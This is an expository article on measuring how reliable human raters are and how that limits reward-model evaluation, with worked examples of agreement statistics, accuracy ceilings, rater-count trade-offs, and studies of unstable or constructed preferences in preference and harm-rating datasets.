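The scales for warmth and anger both ran from 0 to 100. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports the same shifts of about 2 degrees for the published version. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years' change in hostility between American parties. The intervals only just exclude zero, though. The final survey came one day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted, and the changes in anger had already faded by then. About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

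This is stronger evidence than a correlation with two raters, because using the scores to rearrange feeds changed an attitude that the researchers measured separately, by asking people about it. It is less clear which feature of the flagged posts caused the change. The control groups saw unchanged feeds rather than feeds in which the extension had moved the same number of milder political posts, so people who saw fewer flagged posts may have warmed to the other party partly because they saw less politics.

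### Robots: progress on a task

A reward model for robots rates attempts at a task from video. RoboReward, an earlier model, scores each attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to score attempts on the same scale and to compare two attempts directly. The model also answers similar questions about written descriptions of the videos.

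GPT-5-mini supplied nearly all the training labels. In about a fifth of pairs, the item with the higher single score lost the direct comparison. The team trusted the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their single scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5. This guarantees consistency, but an error in a comparison now affects the scores as well.

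Wang and colleagues compared the model with human ratings on 1,000 random test cases. The Spearman correlation was 0.42 when the model scored items singly and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs. The RoboReward model of the same size reached 0.38 and 0.49. The paper does not state how many people rated each case, how the team recruited them or how well they agreed with one another, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement is due to model error.

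The paper also reports that the model scored 76 out of 100 for judging progress on a larger human-labelled test, which corresponds to an average error of almost one point on the five-point scale. If the correct scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a program that always answered 3 would get 70, only six points lower.

The team also used the reward models to train a system that generates videos of robots at work. Three judges compared 68 pairs of results, and the majority preferred the new model's version in about 69 per cent of them. The team has not yet shown that this advantage carries over to a physical robot.

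### What counts as the right answer

In the robot case, people can settle a dispute about a score by watching the video. In one clip, a robot told to put an onion in a big pot left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot instead. The new model gave the correct score of 1, while RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter version gave 4. However, the scoring rules cover only the final state, so a robot that swung its arm past someone's face on the way to the pot could still receive a 5.

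A viewer is the best authority on her own feelings. If a model predicts amusement and she was bored, it is wrong about her, though it may be right about most people. The anti-democratic attitude score should match the researchers' rules and also pick out posts that change readers' attitudes. The field experiment bears on whether the score picks out such posts, which agreement between raters can't establish.

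Delphi has the highest percentage of the four but the least independent evidence to check it against. If a critic says the crowdworkers were wrong to approve of an action, no video or later survey can settle the matter, so the critic has to make a moral argument. A perfect score would mean only that Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' judgments, including their mistakes.

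## How reliable are the raters, and what ceiling does that put on a model?

A model that matches human raters on 75 per cent of comparisons may be mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on how often the raters match each other. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* compares an unreliable evaluation to a thermometer whose readings jump about at random and so can't be accurate in any useful sense. Before judging a model's score, researchers need to know how well the raters agree and what score a perfect model could get against their labels.

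### Four ways to measure agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate five answers to the question about the silent friend, from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent):

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Fifth | 5 | 5 | 0 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that two raters rate identically, here three out of five, or 60 per cent. With more than two raters, researchers usually average it over every pair.

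*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Ana used each rating once. Ben used 1 once, 3 twice and 5 twice. If they had assigned their ratings at random, in the same proportions, both would have given a 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.2, a 3 with probability 0.2 × 0.4 and a 5 with probability 0.2 × 0.4. These add up to 0.20, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

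alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, handles missing ratings and lets the researcher decide how much small disagreements count. In this example, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between ratings of the same answer, which is 2/5, or 0.4. The average squared difference across all possible pairs of the ten ratings, regardless of answer, is 4.8. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/4.8, or about 0.92.

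The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. In this table, the variance between answers is 2.5. Ben is slightly more generous than Ana, which adds 0.05, and the remaining inconsistency adds 0.15. The intraclass correlation is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.05 + 0.15), or about 0.93.

Kappa is much lower than alpha and the intraclass correlation because it treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. That would make sense if the numbers stood for unrelated categories, such as types of harm. On a quality scale, a 4 is close to a 5, so alpha or the intraclass correlation better describes how well Ana and Ben agree.

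### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Kappa falls well below raw agreement when one label is rare. Suppose Ana and Ben each flag five of 100 answers as harmful but overlap on only one. They agree on 92 per cent of the answers, yet kappa is only 0.16. If each had flagged half the answers, the same 92 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

The low kappa is informative here, although some researchers see such results as a defect in the statistic. Ana and Ben flagged nine answers between them and agreed on only one of those, so a company that wants to find harmful answers would learn little from their 92 per cent agreement.

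A coefficient can also be low because the items hardly differ, even if the raters are careful. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a reliability of only 0.60 for its ratings of how well language models calibrate their caution. The paper attributes this to little variation among the models, nearly all of which scored close to the maximum, rather than to low agreement among raters. In such a case, adding some worse models would raise the coefficient, but replacing the raters wouldn't.

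### A ceiling for comparisons

To turn agreement between raters into a limit on the model, suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that each rater finds it with the same probability r, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

If two raters agree on 73 per cent of comparisons, the probability r that each is right is about 0.84. A perfect model would therefore match a single rater only about 84 per cent of the time.

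The same reasoning corrects an imperfect model's score. Let m be the probability that the model is right. It matches a rater when both are right or both are wrong, so:

match with a rater = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r)

If raters are right 84 per cent of the time (r = 0.84) and the model matches them 75 per cent of the time, the model would be right about 87 per cent of the time (m ≈ 0.87), more often than the raters.

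This calculation gives the highest ceiling that fits the raters' agreement, because it assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. If instead all raters agreed on 46 per cent of the pairs and chose at random on the other 54 per cent, two raters would agree 73 per cent of the time (46 plus half of 54), and the best possible model would also match a rater only 73 per cent of the time. With 73 per cent agreement, the true ceiling therefore lies between 73 and 84 per cent. For Anthropic's 2022 preference data, where raters reportedly agree about 63 per cent of the time, it lies between 63 and about 75.5 per cent.

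A model's score can also be used to calculate the minimum agreement between raters. Wizwand lists a score of 79.8 per cent for a Skywork model on the human votes in PPE. If that score is genuine, two visitors who saw the same pair of answers would have to agree at least 68 per cent of the time. PPE has only one visitor's vote per conversation, so its data can't be used to check this.

The ceiling is higher when the test compares the model with a majority vote than with a single rater. If three raters are each right 84 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 93 per cent of the time, so a perfect model would score about 93 per cent. A published ceiling is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the test labels came from one rater or several.

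### A ceiling for ratings

When people give scores, researchers use two older formulas. Suppose a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.30. This means that 30 per cent of the variance reflects differences between answers that all raters perceive, and 70 per cent is particular to the rater or the moment. Averaging five raters keeps the shared part and divides the rest by five, which gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14), or 0.68. The *Spearman-Brown formula* expresses this for any number of raters k:

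reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. The result, 0.68, is the correlation we would expect between the average scores of two separate panels of five. Each average is a noisy version of the same underlying scores, and the correlation between the two averages is the product of their correlations with those scores. So each panel's average correlates with the underlying scores at the square root of 0.68, or about 0.83. Even a model that predicted the underlying scores perfectly would correlate with the panel's average at only about 0.83.

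The *correction for attenuation* divides a model's observed correlation by this maximum. If the model correlates at 0.60 with the panel's averages, its estimated correlation with the underlying scores is about 0.73. To raise the maximum to 0.95, the researchers would need 22 raters per answer.

The robot study in the previous section did not report how reliable its raters were, which makes the model's best correlation, 0.55, hard to interpret. It would be about the highest possible if each rating came from one person with a reliability of 0.30, but far below the ceiling if the raters were almost perfectly reliable.

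Some researchers also divide by the square root of the model's own reliability, because a generative judge may give the same answer a different score each time it runs. The result estimates how well the judge would do if its scores were averaged over a very large number of runs, so it overstates how well the judge will do for a developer who plans to run it once.

### Two published ceilings

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten professional designers to judge AI-generated posters, logos, presentations and other graphic designs. Four image generators produced designs from the same prompt, and a panel of five designers compared every pair of results on one criterion, such as typography or colour harmony. There were nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. The best existing model matched the panel's majority on 54.3 per cent of pairs. A small model the team trained on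 the designers' comparisons reached 61.1 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues compare that with a "leave-one-out" ceiling of 74.1 per cent, which they describe as the accuracy of a single designer against the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so each designer's own vote counts towards the majority it is compared with. If five people voted by tossing coins, the formula would give a ceiling of 69 per cent, although no one could beat 50 per cent on that task.

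We can redo the calculation from the published vote counts. The five designers were unanimous on 17.3 per cent of pairs, split four to one on 36.1 per cent and split three to two on 46.6 per cent. If we compare each designer with the majority vote of the other four, and count a tie as half a match, the average designer matches about 60 per cent of the time. On this measure, the trained model was roughly level with a designer, not 13 points behind.

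Even so, a model can do better than one designer. The vote counts imply that any two designers agreed on about 58 per cent of pairs on average. If all pairs were equally hard, each designer would be right about 70 per cent of the time, and a perfect model would match the majority of five on about 83 per cent of pairs. The clearest evidence of model error comes from the pairs on which all five designers agreed. The trained model chose their favourite only 65 per cent of the time, and disagreement among the designers can't explain those mistakes.

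*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a formula for scoring itineraries for a travel planner run by the booking company Trip.com. The formula combines fixed rules with some ratings from a language model. To set its weights, the team collected 1,468 comparisons between itineraries. Three travel experts judged each pair and could choose either itinerary or reject both. Two experts gave the same answer 71.69 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.54.

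With three possible answers, two experts can both be wrong and still disagree, so the agreement formula becomes r² + (1 − r)²/2, where r is an expert's accuracy. Solving for r gives a typical expert an accuracy of 83.9 per cent, which Qu and colleagues call the human reliability ceiling. They tested their assumptions by checking how often all three experts agreed. Independent errors at the rate this accuracy implies would produce agreement on 59.4 per cent of pairs, and the experts agreed on 59.0 per cent.

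TripScore matched the experts on 60.29 per cent of pairs. The correction raises this to 68.9 per cent, or about 82 per cent of the ceiling. The correction is too generous because it assumes that each label came from one expert, whereas the 60.29 per cent measures agreement with the majority of three. On the same assumptions, the majority would be right about 96 per cent of the time, so correcting for its mistakes would add only a percentage point or two. The 82 per cent figure also sounds better than it is, because choosing between the two routes by coin toss would match the majority half the time and reach 66 per cent of the ceiling by the same calculation.

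### When disagreement isn't error

All these corrections assume that raters who disagree with the majority have made a mistake. But two groups of raters can have the same 73 per cent agreement rate for different reasons. In the first group, everyone would prefer answer A after reading both answers properly, but raters are tired and choose at random in about a third of cases. In the second, everyone reads carefully, and 84 per cent want A while 16 per cent want B. Correcting the model's score upwards is fair for the first group, because the labels contain errors. For the second, a "perfect" model that always predicts A is wrong about 16 per cent of the people, and the corrected score does not show this.

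Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a comparison of two chat answers typically has no true label, since raters may legitimately want different things. They cite several works that found "noise" rates above 20 per cent in preference datasets. In their model of a rater, a careless judgement is a coin toss and a careful one is like a random draw from the population's preferences, so two careful raters can disagree without either being wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* adds that the instructions may also have several valid readings, so one rater could reasonably give an answer more than one rating.

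Zhu and colleagues tried to find out whether the designers disagreed because of individual noise or because they formed factions. They looked for cycles, in which most designers prefer the first image to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Random rankings would produce a cycle for about 21 per cent of prompts. The designers produced one for between 6 and 15 per cent, depending on the criterion, and the team concluded that they shared a weak common taste, with individual noise, and did not form factions. The figures suggest that the designers weren't choosing at random. They are weaker evidence against factions, because if three designers shared one consistent taste and two shared another, the three would win every vote and there would be no cycles.

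These corrections therefore suit raters who stand in for a company's designers, but not raters who are there to show what a population wants.

### Generalizability theory

A single reliability figure also hides where the inconsistency comes from. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational and psychological tests in 1972, divides the variance in ratings among several sources. Suppose a group of raters scores the same answers on two or more days, and the variance divides up like this (the numbers are invented):

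| Source of variance | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.30 | Some answers are better than others |
| Raters | 0.10 | Some raters are stricter than others |
| Occasions | 0.01 | Everybody is a little stricter on some days |
| Items × raters | 0.25 | Particular raters consistently like particular answers |
| Items × occasions | 0.02 | Some answers do better on some days |
| Raters × occasions | 0.02 | Some raters are stricter on some days |
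| Remainder | 0.30 | Everything else, including slips |

A *generalizability study* estimates these shares, and a *decision study* uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be. For ranking answers, only the sources that can change the order matter: the two interactions that involve items, and the remainder. Each is divided by the number of raters, the number of occasions, or both. With one rating per answer, the reliability is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.30), or 0.34. Five raters who score the answers once would raise it to 0.70. One rater who scores them on five days would raise it to only 0.49, because her lasting tastes would remain in the average. The Spearman-Brown formula is the special case in which only the number of raters changes.

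Strictness also matters when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off, such as when a company blocks every answer with a harm rating above 3. The *index of dependability*, which measures reliability for such decisions, also counts the variance due to raters and occasions as error. In the example, it is 0.65 for five raters on one day. Real raters can differ greatly in strictness. When Zhu and colleagues asked designers to flag elements unrelated to the prompt, one designer reported major problems in 3 per cent of images and another in 26 per cent.

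*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies the theory to repeated questions put to chatbots about brands. It notes that the intraclass correlation is also a special case of the theory, and argues that the theory improves on a single coefficient by showing which part of a study to enlarge. The same reasoning can show that scores depend more on the rater than on what is rated, as *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) found by crossing patients with several language models, templates and answer formats.

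The method can't separate raters' lasting tastes from momentary slips if each rater scores each item only once. Researchers have to ask the same people again to see which answers change. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, has 14,400 scores but only one per combination, so it has to treat the highest-order interaction as error. Small samples also make the results less precise. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) had seven AI raters but only two human ones, too few for more than a very rough estimate of how much human raters vary.

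Even with ideal data, the researcher has to decide what counts as error. The standard formulas treat the items × raters interaction variance as error. But if raters consistently prefer different answers because their values differ, that variance is part of what a value model ought to capture.

### More items or more raters?

A team with a budget of 1,000 ratings might collect one rating for each of 1,000 items, or 100 ratings for each of ten. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to compare these options. The researchers started from real datasets in which several people had rated each item, and simulated a panel of raters and two models. One model's answers had the same distribution as the human ones, and the other model was a slightly altered copy of the first. Both models, like the human panel, gave several answers per item. The researchers then checked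 whether a test would correctly show the first model to be better at the usual significance level, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings.

The best division depended mainly on how the test scored the models. *Accuracy* checks only whether a model's most common answer is the same as the raters' most common answer. *Total variation* measures the gap between the two distributions. If 60 per cent of people call a comment toxic and the model implies 80 per cent, accuracy counts a full match, while total variation records a gap of 0.20. For each measure, the table gives the smallest budget that separated the models and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget:

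| Dataset | Most common answer (accuracy) | Spread of opinion (total variation) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES, safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code, offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Many researchers collect three to five ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary by two members of the team, Korn and Welty (2026) say that this is often too few and that more than ten are often needed. That is right for measuring the spread of opinion. If a population is split 60–40, most of a random group of five raters will choose the less popular answer about 32 per cent of the time, so five ratings give a poor estimate of the split. For measuring accuracy on the three datasets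 above, however, three to five raters per item are too many, and the money would be better spent on rating new items. An exception was a question with 12 possible answers about job-related tweets, where 100 raters per item worked best for accuracy, probably because it takes more people to find the most common of 12 answers than of two.

Adding raters per item can make a comparison between two models less accurate because it makes the worse model look better. The worse model's errors are random, so with enough answers per item they tend to cancel out, and its most common answer becomes the right one. If the total number of ratings is fixed, adding raters also leaves fewer items, so chance affects the result more. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings, the better model came out ahead 86 per cent of the time with one rating per item, but only 23 per cent of the time with 250 ratings for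 each of ten items.

An earlier paper, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), similarly found that one rating per document gave more stable rankings of systems than two ratings per document on half as many documents. It had only three ratings per document, so it couldn't test large panels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026), from the Rochester and Google team, found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures.

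There are several reasons not to copy the numbers in the table. They come from a search for the clearest statistical difference between two models. When Pandita and colleagues looked instead for the narrowest confidence interval, the best number of raters for total variation on the same three datasets fell to between five and seven. At 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments. That may be enough to detect random errors, but a real reward model may fail on one kind of question, such as medical advice, and eight items could easily miss it. The team did not explore other kinds of error, and says it lacked the budget to check the results on newly collected ratings.

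The simulations also treated each rating as if it came from a new person, although most raters judge many items. A strict rater makes every item she sees look worse, so 20 ratings from her contain less information than 20 ratings from different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulations and kept track of who had rated what. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Once the simulation preserved those batches, the number of ratings needed to separate the models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. In DICES, where all 123 raters judged every conversation, the best number of raters per item for measuring average error rose from 40 to 100.

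If a reward-model benchmark reports only how often the model picks the more popular answer, these results favour collecting many comparisons with one or two raters each. Testing whether a score gap matches the real split of opinion takes dozens of raters per comparison. In both cases, the team has to record which rater gave which label to know how many independent opinions it has.

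## Do raters' answers express settled values?

Two raters may disagree because they hold different views. But a rater who gives two different answers to the same question may have changed her mind, misread the question, or never had an opinion and picked an answer because the form required one. If a reward model is trained on only one of her answers, its training data doesn't show which of these happened.

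### Two older findings about survey answers

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's answers in different years were only weakly correlated. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did, whereas gradual changes of mind should have made answers less alike after four years than after two. Converse inferred that some people held stable views and many others answered more or less at random. Answers with no opinion behind them became known as *non-attitudes*.

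Later researchers disagreed about how common non-attitudes are, since people with firm views can also give unstable answers to a vague question. Kinder (2006), in *Belief systems today*, accepted that non-attitudes matter but argued that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much study.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995. People may care about a question but have no existing ranking of the options, so they form *constructed preferences* while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher value on a numerical scale. A rater might likewise choose the brief, practical answer about the silent friend in a comparison, yet give the warm answer a higher score when she rates each one alone. Neither response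 is random, but a reward model would learn to score the brief answer higher from her comparison and the warm answer higher from her ratings.

### A way to sort raters' answers

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to reward-model data. They sort raters' answers into four kinds, shown here with examples from a set of rated chatbot conversations:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example: one rater's scores out of 100 | Suggested treatment |
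|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | The same reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or a slip | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
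| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not a firm one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

Four consistency tests have been proposed to check whether raters' answers express settled values. In a *temporal* test, raters answer the same question again later, and in a *framing* test, they answer it in different words. An *order* test swaps the two answers on the screen. A *cross-item* test checks whether a rater takes a similar position on different questions about the same value. A rater who consistently reads "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend would pass all four.

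The tests detect instability better than they identify its cause. Ghafouri and colleagues link answers that change over time to non-attitudes, and answers that change with wording to constructed preferences, but wording could easily sway someone with no opinion too. They therefore also consider whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content.

### How often raters contradicted themselves

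The team looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the replies from 1 to 100 on a slider that did not show the number. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were, 15,000 in total.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

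Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 flagged pairs had identical prompts and replies. In nearly all the others, the rater scored two different replies to the same prompt and may have liked one better. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 54.9 per cent of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, but does not explain why it has so many more pairs.

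The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differed in harmfulness. In one of the four, one prompt asked for a more graphic account of children abusing a cat. In about 106 of the 240 flagged cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

The other three pairs made the same request in different words, and they provide better evidence. Raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. Two of these pairs show why it matters whether the changes go in one direction:

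- Two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems got average scores of 80 and 65. One rater gave them 100 and 0. Averaging over more raters would not remove a 15-point effect of wording.
- Two requests about finding weaknesses in an app got average scores of 48 and 49, although 22 per cent of raters changed their score by more than 30 points. These changes almost cancelled out.

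### The 44 identical exchanges

In their closest look at changes over time, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given different scores to the same reply, from the same chatbot, to the same prompt. They classed 25 (57 per cent) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The 57 per cent comes from cases selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, and the paper does not report how many identical exchanges received similar scores. The team acknowledges that this rules out any estimate of base rates, so the figure cannot be read as the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes.

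Some of the 44 may not be changes over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people scored two replies from the same chatbot together, and a chatbot can easily produce the same short reply twice. A rater who sees "You're welcome!" twice on one screen may assume that the task calls for two different scores. The difference between her scores would then come from a flaw in the task and wouldn't be evidence about her opinions.

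The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about greetings, then classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They classified seven of the eight factual cases the same way, but none of the four value-laden ones. These cases therefore give little support to the worry that raters have no opinions about values. They suggest that a 100-point scale is a poor way to rate greetings, and the team recommends filtering out such exchanges or asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

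### Are inconsistent raters more lenient about harm?

The team's most consequential claim is that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an *inconsistency ratio* for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within a theme / expected variance of her scores in random groups of prompts of the same size

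A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as among randomly chosen prompts, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Across raters, the ratio correlated with the average harm score at −0.65. Raters with below-median ratios scored prompts 13 points higher on average than the rest.

However, raters who call nearly everything very harmful have less room to vary. Dividing by each rater's own variance corrects for some differences in how people use the scale, but not for this one. Suppose two raters score five requests about weapons, from mild to dangerous, and both give 0 to five harmless requests that belong to no theme:

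| Rater | Scores for the weapons requests | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 | less than 0.01 |
| Lenient | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 1.13 |

In this invented example, neither rater contradicts herself, and the lenient one distinguishes more carefully between mild and dangerous requests. The formula still makes her answers look random. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to harmful, so this effect could well explain part of the −0.65. Estimating how much would require repeated prompts or a simulation of raters who differ only in strictness.

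The same problem affects the finding that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. According to the appendix, the team repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the test covered all 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3 per cent. The two counts together make 18.7 per cent, which may be the source of the 18.6 figure, but the paper does not give the calculation.

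The team also did not report how many verdicts would change if it removed half the raters at random. Some would, because many prompts were chosen to divide opinion. If the ratio partly measures leniency, filtering by it removes people with a more permissive view of harm. Li and colleagues found that raters' education and experience of toxicity, and how these interact with a prompt's content, help explain who disagrees. This makes it hard to treat most of the disagreement as noise.

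### How Ghafouri and colleagues answer objections

One objection is that the inconsistency is just inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and type of content. But raters who pass an attention check may still not read every later item closely, and carelessness is an obvious explanation for a score of 47 given to a reply that only repeats the question.

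Another objection is that existing statistical methods can handle unstable answers. If a rater picks answer A 75 per cent of the time, a developer can record a weak preference for A. The team agrees that this is often right for constructed preferences, but worries that a developer using the same model would also attribute a weak preference to a rater who has none, or who is responding to the order of the answers. Collecting more data would not correct such errors if they were always in the same direction.

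Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human judgements still matter in safety training, personalisation and evaluation, in reply to the suggestion that developers will soon rely less on human feedback. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across datasets, or whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model. Their evidence better supports the more modest claim in an earlier abstract, that the usual assumption about preferences "warrants systematic examination".

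### Asking the same moral question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran the direct test that PRISM and PluriHarms lack. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, they asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained and number of dependents. People answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order.

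In the larger of two experiments, which analysed data from 52 people, nearly everyone gave the same answer every time to the three easy questions. On the three controversial ones, people departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time, so even a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would have been wrong about one time in eight. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent for controversial questions across both experiments.

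Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. Leaving out quick responses made no significant difference to stability, and on the controversial questions people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one question). The team then estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. People changed their answers more often when the two scores were close, with a Spearman correlation of 0.54 between the score gap and stability on the controversial questions. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern for someone with real but weak preferences, which is quite different from Converse's picture of people answering at random.

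Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person gave the same answer to about 80 per cent of all possible questions. But when the team simulated a person who followed fixed rules perfectly, the models agreed on only 89 per cent, because 60 answers are too few to determine a person's rules exactly. Estimation error therefore probably accounts for more than half of the apparent instability.

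In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the question involved several trade-offs. A trained model's error rate was 5 to 16 per cent higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for stable respondents.

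The sessions also allow a version of Converse's test. Models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This would not happen if people were only answering at random, so at least some of them were changing how they decided. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer features, while others varied with no clear pattern. Relying on fewer features might mean that a person had worked out what mattered to her, or that she was bored after so many questions about kidney allocation.

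Choices alone can't show whether a rater who changed an answer was careless or still forming a view, but interviews can help. When an interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani et al., 2025) changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Another came to treat a patient's expected working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. These people constructed their preferences while answering, and their later answers may well be better. A filter that removed everyone who changed an answer would remove these participants along with careless raters. Keswani and colleagues argue that the reason for the change should determine whether an AI system follows the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else.

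### Can working conditions change the answers?

A rater's judgement may also shift with her working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to check for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They define *rater state* as a person's current mood, attention and ability to regulate emotion. Someone who has spent hours reading conversations about self-harm might start to prefer the warm answer about the silent friend over the practical one.

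In their model, stressful conditions affect a fraction f of judgements and raise the chance of choosing the warm answer by δ in each, so the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53–47, and a reward model that fits this split exactly scores the warm answer 0.12 higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove that difference. Shared conditions also reduce the information a large workforce provides. If raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

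These numbers are illustrative and were not measured. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift among preference raters. They instead cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who often work for the same kinds of contractor, and research showing that mood affects judgement in general.

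They do say how the idea could be tested. It predicts that raters increasingly favour unconditional validation as their exposure to distressing material grows, but only companies with individual rating histories can check this. The idea would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after researchers allowed for changes in topic, chatbot version and instructions. An ordinary repeat test could miss the problem, because a rater who is equally strained on both occasions may give the same answer twice.

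### A cheap repeat-item check

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5 to 8 per cent of their items a second time, preferably in another session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgement. Repeating 5 per cent of the items adds 500 judgements and $250 to a budget of $5,000.

They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to justify dismissing a rater. A rater who matches herself on 16 of 20 repeated comparisons could plausibly have a long-run consistency anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. The 500 repeats together would estimate the five raters' overall consistency to within about 4 percentage points.

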